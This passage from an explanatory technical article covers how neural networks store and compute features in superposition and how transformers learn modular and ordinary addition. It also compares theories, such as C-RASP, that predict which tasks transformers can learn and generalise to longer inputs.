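If the network instead drops the second feature and outputs its average, the cost is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

The two losses are equal at p ≈ 0.57 for I = 1 and at p ≈ 0.16 for I = 0.1. Below these values of p, storing both features is better, so the best weights jump directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues found a similar jump both in their calculations and in trained networks.

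They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, as we'd expect for five features in two dimensions. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

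Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement, especially in two dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues trained each of these networks several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. When they made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

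Correlations between features also affect the geometry. In the pentagon, two neighbours that are active together give exactly the right output, while two features that aren't neighbours erase each other. Features that tend to occur together should therefore be neighbours if they can't be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks put such features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. The networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

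### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute something new from its input instead of rebuilding it. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. An exact answer takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron handled a single feature when the inputs were dense, but when they were very sparse, every neuron helped with many features and the network computed approximate absolute values for more of them.

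*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the limits of this when a network must compute the AND of every pair of m inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with 1,000 inputs, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only if at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of two particular inputs, we average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If there are 10,000 neurons and each input connects to a random 5% of them, any two inputs share about 25 neurons.

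- If both inputs are active and no others are, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
- If one of the two is active along with an unrelated third input, only the shared neurons that also connect to the third input respond. These are about 5% of the 25, so the average is about 0.05.

So the 10,000 neurons compute approximate answers for about 50 times as many pairs. The error depends mainly on how many inputs are active at once. The total number of inputs also matters, because with so many pairs, some will have unlucky overlaps.

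Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, but the power in their proof is 8. For m = 1,000, log⁸ m is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons grows for very large m and doesn't show that the method saves neurons at m = 1,000.

A layer must be wider if its inputs are already in superposition, as they would be inside a larger network. It then needs a width of about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a deep network, small errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct them, which raises the required width to about m^(2/3).

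A wide enough layer with random weights also provably makes all these ANDs readable. So finding that a linear readout can recover a combination of features doesn't show that the network uses it.

### How many features n neurons can compute

Adler and Shavit proved a lower limit for a harder task, in which one architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs when given suitable weights. The weights have to specify which pairs are on the list. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits, and specifying a list of 10,000 takes about 190,000 bits. If these bits have to fit into a single n × n matrix of 16-bit numbers, n must be at least 109.

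In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. For square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit show that this holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs. Hänni and colleagues can use much smaller widths because they compute the AND of every pair, which is a single fixed function, so the weights don't have to record a choice of pairs.

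Adler and Shavit also give a construction with a width of order √m′ log m′, close to the lower limit. In its simplest case, each AND gets its own random set of neurons. Both inputs feed into that set, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are active. Further steps average over the set, remove the interference and compress the results for the next layer. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small trained networks.

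Together, the bounds show that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. A layer of n neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with n, but for these tasks it can compute at most about n²/log n. The construction also depends heavily on sparsity, because the number of neurons it needs includes a factor of v2ᵛ for v active inputs. That factor is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

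These constructions don't establish which solutions training finds. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, but the network had plenty of parameters and wasn't close to the theoretical limits.

### The compressed-computation objection

A network can also appear to compute in superposition when it is doing something simpler. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. If an active input is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6. A network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average error of about 0.083 per feature. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all the features alike.

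Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident in the set-up. The network stored its inputs in random directions that weren't quite at right angles, and a residual connection carried the resulting interference to the output. In effect, this changed the target from ReLU(x) to

ReLU(x) + Mx

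where the matrix M mixes the features. The network could reduce its loss by approximating M, which doesn't require computing any extra ReLUs. The advantage grew with the size of M (up to a point) and vanished when M was zero. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with M and continued its training without it, the loss immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above.

The original network is therefore a poor example of computation in superposition, but training may still be able to produce a good one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network with two different losses. With the usual squared error, it still computed half the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally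 well.

A fourth-power loss favours many small errors over a few large ones. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half its features and 0 on the others, and another has an error of e on all of them. The second network has the lower squared loss only if e is below 0.71, but it has the lower fourth-power loss whenever e is below 0.84. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced the same kind of solution.

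They then worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately invert this code. To test this explanation, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size. The second feature then had the largest output in every case.

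A simplified network that kept the same sets but used two values for the input weights and one scale for the output weights had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. Replacing the learned sets with well-spaced artificial ones worked equally well. The simple solution, which ignores half the features, had about 28 times the trained network's loss. These results are good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, and the code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. But the inputs were very sparse, with two active features on average, and language models are usually trained with a different loss.

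### Feature geometry in language models

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were at least partly specific to their toy problem, where the features were independent, equally important and equally sparse.

The shapes can disappear even in the toy problem when features are rarely active. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), reports the angles of the pentagon when each feature was active 25% of the time, but no clean geometry at 0.1%. Many features of language are probably rarer still. Elhage and colleagues point out that a minor public figure may come up less than once in a million tokens.

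Interference may carry over from toy problems to language models better than the shapes do. Olah and colleagues looked at the effective connections between features, which are the entries of WᵀW in the toy problem. When they trained two toy networks from different random seeds, the useful connections were positive in both, while the connections caused by interference were unrelated between the two. They had seen a similar pattern in one-layer language models. The match is suggestive, but it was better when they stopped training the toy networks early. They also needed a more complicated toy problem to reproduce how useful and interfering connections overlap in size in the language model. They call all these findings preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

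Other work suggests that language models arrange features by meaning. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have found categories forming geometric shapes in language models, but that these shapes differ from the regular ones in the toy problem. It also cites a finding that language models represent whole numbers along a helix. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align the directions of related features to share information between them, instead of keeping all important features as close to perpendicular as possible. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings.

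A model trained on the toy problem places correlated features side by side when it has too few dimensions, but the task doesn't reward aligning features for having similar meanings, because the model only has to reconstruct each one separately. This matters for steering a language model by strengthening or weakening a feature, which often changes other features too. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly attributed these side effects to random superposition. If related features overlap because of their meanings, many of the side effects should be predictable from those meanings, and adding dimensions wouldn't necessarily remove them.

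## Modular addition: a learned solution nobody designed

The pentagon in the previous section only stored features. Networks that learn modular addition also arrange their inputs around circles, but they use the circles to compute. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and give the remainder after dividing the sum by p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, so the answer is 2. The network doesn't have to carry digits, as it would in ordinary addition, or keep a running sum over a long input.

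### Two solutions a designer might write

One obvious solution is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs. For p = 113, it needs 113² = 12,769 entries.

A shorter solution is to add and wrap round, by computing s = a + b and subtracting p if s is at least p. The step function from the hand-coded adders can do this with two neurons:

r = s − p [ReLU(s − p + 1) − ReLU(s − p)]

For s = 9 and p = 7, this gives 9 − 7(3 − 2) = 2. A parabola of scores can then pick out the answer, as it did for digits.

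Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main network had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it can't have been relying on a table of the training examples. It wasn't adding and wrapping round either.

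### Adding angles

The network treats each number as an angle. It uses several frequencies, which are whole numbers k, and at frequency k the number a lies at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

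   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the scores are:

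| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The margin grows to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.5 with three, because a wrong answer that scores nearly as high at one frequency scores much lower at another.

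The extra frequencies matter much more when p is large. For p = 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

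### Why the algorithm suits a transformer

A transformer can easily implement most of this algorithm because most of it is linear or a simple lookup. The embedding matrix stores a separate vector for each token, so it can hold any table of cosines and sines. The third step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output matrices can store. Only the second step has to multiply two quantities that depend on the input.

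Attention can do this multiplication, because a head multiplies its weights by its values and both depend on the input. Suppose the value is x for the first number and y for the second, and the head gives the first a weight of ½ + γ(x − y) and the second the rest. Its output is then

(x + y)/2 + γ(x − y)²

which includes the product −2γxy. With x = cos(wa) and y = cos(wb), this is a product that the second step needs. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads worked roughly this way, each at one frequency. The MLP supplied the other products approximately.

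The algorithm also needs no test of whether the sum has reached p. Wrapping happens automatically because an angle of 9/7 of a turn is the same as 2/7 of a turn. Adding and then wrapping round requires a sharp step between 112 and 113, and the network must first learn to order 113 unrelated tokens along a line. With the parabola, scores can exceed 12,000 for p = 113, but the right answer scores only 1 more than its neighbours. Training used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions that clearly separate the right answer from the others using small weights. This plausibly explains why training tends to produce circles, but does not prove it.

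### Testing the explanation by removing frequencies

To test whether the network needs the cosines found in its weights, Nanda and colleagues split its output scores into frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

They did a similar test on the MLP, whose effect on the output should pass through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

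Networks trained from four other random seeds used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between seeds. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm.

### Grokking

The main network fitted its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on other pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This is another example of grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five key frequencies at each stage and measured the loss on the training examples. If the network had only memorised those examples, removing the frequencies should hardly change the loss.

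This loss began to rise soon after pass 1,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm. Between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly fell. Calculating this measure requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, and it can't be used to predict when the test loss will drop.

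Grokking also needs the right amount of data. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalised immediately, and with 20% or less it didn't generalise within 40,000 passes. It also failed to generalise without weight decay or another penalty or source of noise that discourages memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

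*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that grokking also occurs in deep networks other than transformers, though some researchers had suspected it was peculiar to them. It therefore seems to come from how networks train rather than from a constraint of the transformer architecture.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They call the one above the clock algorithm, because it adds angles as we do when we read a clock. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed to be equal, so its heads could only add or average the two inputs, not multiply them.

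This network also put the numbers on circles, but it used the midpoint between the two inputs. With p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs have the answer 2:

| Pair | Distance of midpoint from the centre | Direction from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | Towards 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.90 | Away from 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | Towards 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.22 | Away from 1 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The points nearest to a line form two opposite slices, which is where the name "pizza" comes from. To find the answer, the network has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do this, because

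|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most about 0.17. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. If t is the angle of the line, the network gets the cosine of the full sum without multiplying its inputs. Each candidate then scores roughly

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is small when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. When p is even, some pairs are exactly opposite, and their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

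The first factor can be used to tell the algorithms apart. The right answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, as expected from the pizza algorithm, but not in a standard transformer. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. That single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, but three circles together gave it for 91.4%, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

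Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of equal and learned attention weights. Networks tended to use the pizza when attention was mostly equal and the clock when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock, possibly because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights are still single numbers.

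Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. These results are hard to compare with Nanda and colleagues' claim that all their networks used one algorithm, because many of Zhong and colleagues' transformers had weakened attention and the test for circles was strict.

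It is also debatable how different the clock and the pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders on division by 5 and 7 together identify any whole number below 35. In a network with p = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 numbers, so it gives something like a remainder on division by 4. Several such rough remainders together identify the answer.

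### What networks learn for other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Another is the set of all shuffles of five items. Researchers have trained networks on various groups to combine two operations from the same group, and have disagreed about the algorithm these networks learn.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises the Fourier algorithm. It proposes that the network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The score of a candidate c is the sum of the diagonal entries of

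ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the scores of networks trained on modular addition. It explained only 46% to 68% in three networks trained on the symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon, and 59% in one network trained on shuffles of five items.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offers a rival explanation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a group is divided into by a smaller group inside it. For example, all the shuffles that send item 1 to position 3 form a coset. If a network works out which coset contains the answer in each of several different divisions, only one shuffle will fit them all. The rough remainders in modular addition are similar, but they can only be approximate when p is prime, because the group then contains no smaller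 group except the trivial one.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both explanations left out much of the networks' internal structure, and proposed one that combines them. It tested the combined explanation by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with less computation than checking every input. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the others did not fit the explanation, so there may be no single algorithm that all of them learn.

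### A construction is only a hypothesis

For p = 113, the lookup table, adding and wrapping round, and a working clock or pizza network all give the same answers for all 12,769 input pairs, so we can't determine which one a network uses from its outputs alone. A hand-written construction is a hypothesis about how a trained network computes its answers, and we have to test it by examining the network's internals.

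The test also has to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Removing frequencies can give good evidence that a network isn't adding and wrapping round, but it doesn't separate the clock from the pizza, because both depend on a few frequencies. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues had to look at how the scores varied with a − b. Tests for other constructions, such as the weighted sum for carries or pointer doubling, also have to rule out rival explanations.

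### How large language models add

Ordinary addition in language models is a good test of Nanda's guess that the Fourier details wouldn't generalize, because the models learn addition from text and the answers don't wrap around.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number a roughly as a combination of a itself and

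cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a helix because it circles while also moving along a line. The periods suit decimal numbers. For 27 + 48, the circle with period 10 adds 7 and 8 to get a last digit of 5, while the line and the circle with period 100 show that the sum is near 75, not 65 or 85. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar split, in which MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer and attention layers handled the remainders.

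Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J, one of the three models, uses the helix. They gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation of the right number and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

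Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so the evidence that the models represent numbers on circles is stronger than the evidence that they use the clock algorithm. They acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses.

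Circles in a model's number representations are weak evidence by themselves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in language models generally. In models trained only on addition, whether the circles appeared depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. When each number was a single token, the representations also varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. These models could evidently learn to add in more than one way.

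Researchers also disagree about whether language models do arithmetic with an algorithm or with many separate heuristics, as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) recounts. The two descriptions may overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but a group of such neurons can represent an angle on the circle with period 10.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found groups like this in Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, form clusters with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

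Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama questions that call for modular addition, such as which month is six months after August. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and later layers turn 14 into February, much like the short solution a designer might write. It does this rather than add angles modulo 12, even though it represents the months in a circle. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of a months question into an addition problem, it tended to output the full sum, such as 14.

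Nanda's guess was too pessimistic about the representation, since large models do use circles, sums over several frequencies and clusters of neurons for each frequency. But their frequencies come from the decimal system instead of varying with the random seed, and Llama doesn't wrap around the way the small networks do, even on a task where that method would work. Feucht and colleagues studied only this one model and caution that others may work differently.

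Llama also seems to have the most trouble with wrapping. When the offset was at most twelve months, it got 82% of the months questions right, and most of its errors were on questions that went past December. It did worse on larger offsets, such as twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues took the internal results from questions Llama had answered wrongly and inserted them into addition problems, it output the correct sum 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, a step that the small networks' circles make unnecessary.

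## Theories of difficulty tested on trained transformers

Each limit in the earlier sections came from an argument about one kind of task. A general theory of difficulty uses a single criterion to sort every task into easy or hard. With a reliable criterion, we could predict whether a transformer would learn a new task before training it. Several such theories exist, and they disagree about tasks as simple as majority.

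### Programs that can only count

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced one of these theories, C-RASP (Counting RASP), in 2024. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for studying what causal transformers can do. A task is easy in this theory if a single C-RASP program solves it at every input length.

A program is a fixed list of operations, each of which computes a whole number or a true-or-false value at every position. Only one operation moves information between positions. This is the prefix count

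C(i) = #[j ≤ i : P(j)]

which gives the number of positions up to i where P is true. The other operations work at a single position. They add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not". As *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) explains, a program accepts a string if its last operation gives "true" at the last position.

A program for majority compares the number of ones with the number of zeros. A program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, then counts the positions at which the closing brackets are ahead. The string is balanced if the final numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and the closing brackets were never ahead. For the string ) ( the counts are:

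| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Positions so far with closing brackets ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final numbers of brackets match, but the last row ends at 1, so the program rejects the string.

A transformer can run such a program with uniform attention. For each count, a head computes the fraction of positions where P is true, which is enough to compare counts.

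We can prove that parity has no C-RASP program by looking at strings that contain only ones. Suppose that all the true-or-false values computed so far eventually stop changing as the string gets longer. A count of how often one of these values is true then eventually grows by 1 at every step or stays the same. Sums and differences of such counts eventually change by a fixed amount per step, so any comparison between them eventually settles on one answer. Applying this argument to each operation in turn shows that the program's final answer must settle too, but the parity of a string of ones changes every time the string grows by one symbol.

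### A conjecture about short programs

Before researchers used C-RASP to predict length generalisation, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed an informal criterion in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They conjectured that a transformer is likely to solve inputs longer than those in training if it meets three conditions:

1. A single causal transformer can produce the right next token at every input length.
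2. A short program in RASP-L, their restricted form of RASP, does the same.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The idea behind the conjecture is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a way to predict results and don't claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

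RASP-L mainly restricts what a program can do with positions. A program may compare two positions or move from one to the next, but it can't do arithmetic on them, so it can't find the middle of the input by halving its length. Zhou and colleagues exclude such operations because position codes learned for halving numbers up to 20 probably won't work for numbers up to 50.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with learned position vectors on seven tasks. Four had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent letter, sorting, and copying strings without repeated letters. The networks generalised well to longer inputs on all four. On the counting task, networks trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150. The researchers couldn't find short programs for parity, addition, or copying strings made of only two letters, and the networks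 failed to generalise on these. For parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Changing the format of a task gave a stronger test. Zhou and colleagues added a marker before each digit, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then pair digits by matching markers instead of calculating positions. When the network also wrote the units digit first, most runs trained on numbers of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. When it wrote the leading digit first, which needs a much longer program, it failed on these sums until the researchers made long carries common in training. This fits the third condition, because a simpler program that handles only short carries gets almost all random sums right.

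Written steps helped with parity because each step has a short program. On the most-frequent-letter task, Zhou and colleagues chose steps that seem natural to people but have no short program, and the networks did worse with these steps than with none.

A weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), the advantage of C-RASP is that researchers can prove that a task has no C-RASP program.

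### How position encodings change the available programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs of length up to n/2. It then chooses a transformer that reproduces them and has nearly the lowest possible complexity, a measure that includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position. Including this last term makes the learner less likely to choose a transformer that happens to attend to distances that never occurred in training.

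The theorem covers tasks that one transformer-like construction can solve at every length with limited use of positions. For such a task, once n is large enough, the learner's choice is right on every input of length up to n. Roughly, this is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and the learner discards each wrong one once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake it makes.

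Huang and colleagues use C-RASP to show that particular tasks meet the theorem's conditions. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning* explains that plain C-RASP gives guarantees for transformers with no position encoding, and a version with positional operations gives them for transformers with learned position vectors. These operations can refer to a position a fixed distance back or test whether a position is odd or even.

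For example, by the argument above, plain C-RASP can't decide whether the length of a string of ones is even, but a position code that alternates between two values makes this easy. The same code doesn't solve parity, because zeros can separate the ones by any distance. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) notes that parity and the flip-flop task are both outside C-RASP even with positions, and that transformers trained on them fail to generalise to longer inputs.

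The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive notion of length generalisation its authors know of. It also recounts a proof that no algorithm can compute the required length for every C-RASP program. A more restricted version of C-RASP with finite precision has a computable bound, but the bound is exponential. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent or rotary encoding.

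### Seven theories

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories in October 2026. They applied each theory's criterion to the same tasks and proved new results where no prediction existed.

- Star-free describes causal transformers whose heads each attend to exactly one position. It can test the order of symbols but can't count them.
- AC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. It is an upper limit for transformers with the same kind of attention but no causal mask, and it also leaves out counting over the whole input.
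- TC⁰ adds threshold gates, so it covers softmax attention. It too is an upper limit, so "easy" only means that the theory doesn't rule the task out.
- C-RASP allows averaging over everything so far, but omits attention that depends on a match between a query and a key.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) is the model of machines exchanging messages that Sanford and colleagues used to study depth. It limits communication but lets each machine do unlimited computation.
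- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) is the model of limited communication across a cut in the text that Tomlinson and colleagues applied to written steps. It also allows unlimited computation, and nobody has proved a formal link between it and transformers.
- Sensitivity classes a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's length. It is the only one of the seven that concerns learning, but it applies only to yes-or-no functions of uniformly random bits.

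### Three experiments

Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions in three ways. They first trained and tested their four-layer network on inputs of the same size, with rotary encoding and 2,048 training steps per run. They counted a task as easy if, with any amount of data, at least one of five seeds reached 90% at size 256, the largest they tried, after the correction for guessing.

To test length generalisation, they trained on mixed sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. They combined three network sizes with nine position encodings and ran five seeds of each of the 27 configurations. A task counted as easy if any one of these 135 networks stayed above 90% throughout.

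They also gave the tasks to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and included three solved examples. They turned reasoning off because the theories describe a single pass through the network. They counted a task as easy if the best model reached 90% at size 128.

In the results below, "nesting" means brackets inside other brackets, and a dash means that the experiment didn't test the same task.

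| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of all bits | None | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Majority | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Parity | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, Sensitivity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Symbol at a given address | Star-free, C-RASP | Easy | – | Hard |
| AND or OR of bits at given addresses | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | – | Hard |
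| Parity of bits at given addresses | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | – | Hard |
| AND or OR of a few hidden bits | None | Easy | Easy | – |
| Parity of a few hidden bits | None | Easy | Easy | – |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One bracket type, limited nesting | None | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| One bracket type, unlimited nesting | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | Hard | Easy | Hard |
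| Two bracket types, limited nesting | None | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Two bracket types, unlimited nesting | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, BAPO | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One-hop induction | C-RASP | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two-hop induction | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Three-hop induction | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Whether a graph has a given edge | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Whether a directed path exists | All that apply | Hard | Hard | Hard |
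| Whether an undirected path exists | All that apply | Hard | Hard | Hard |

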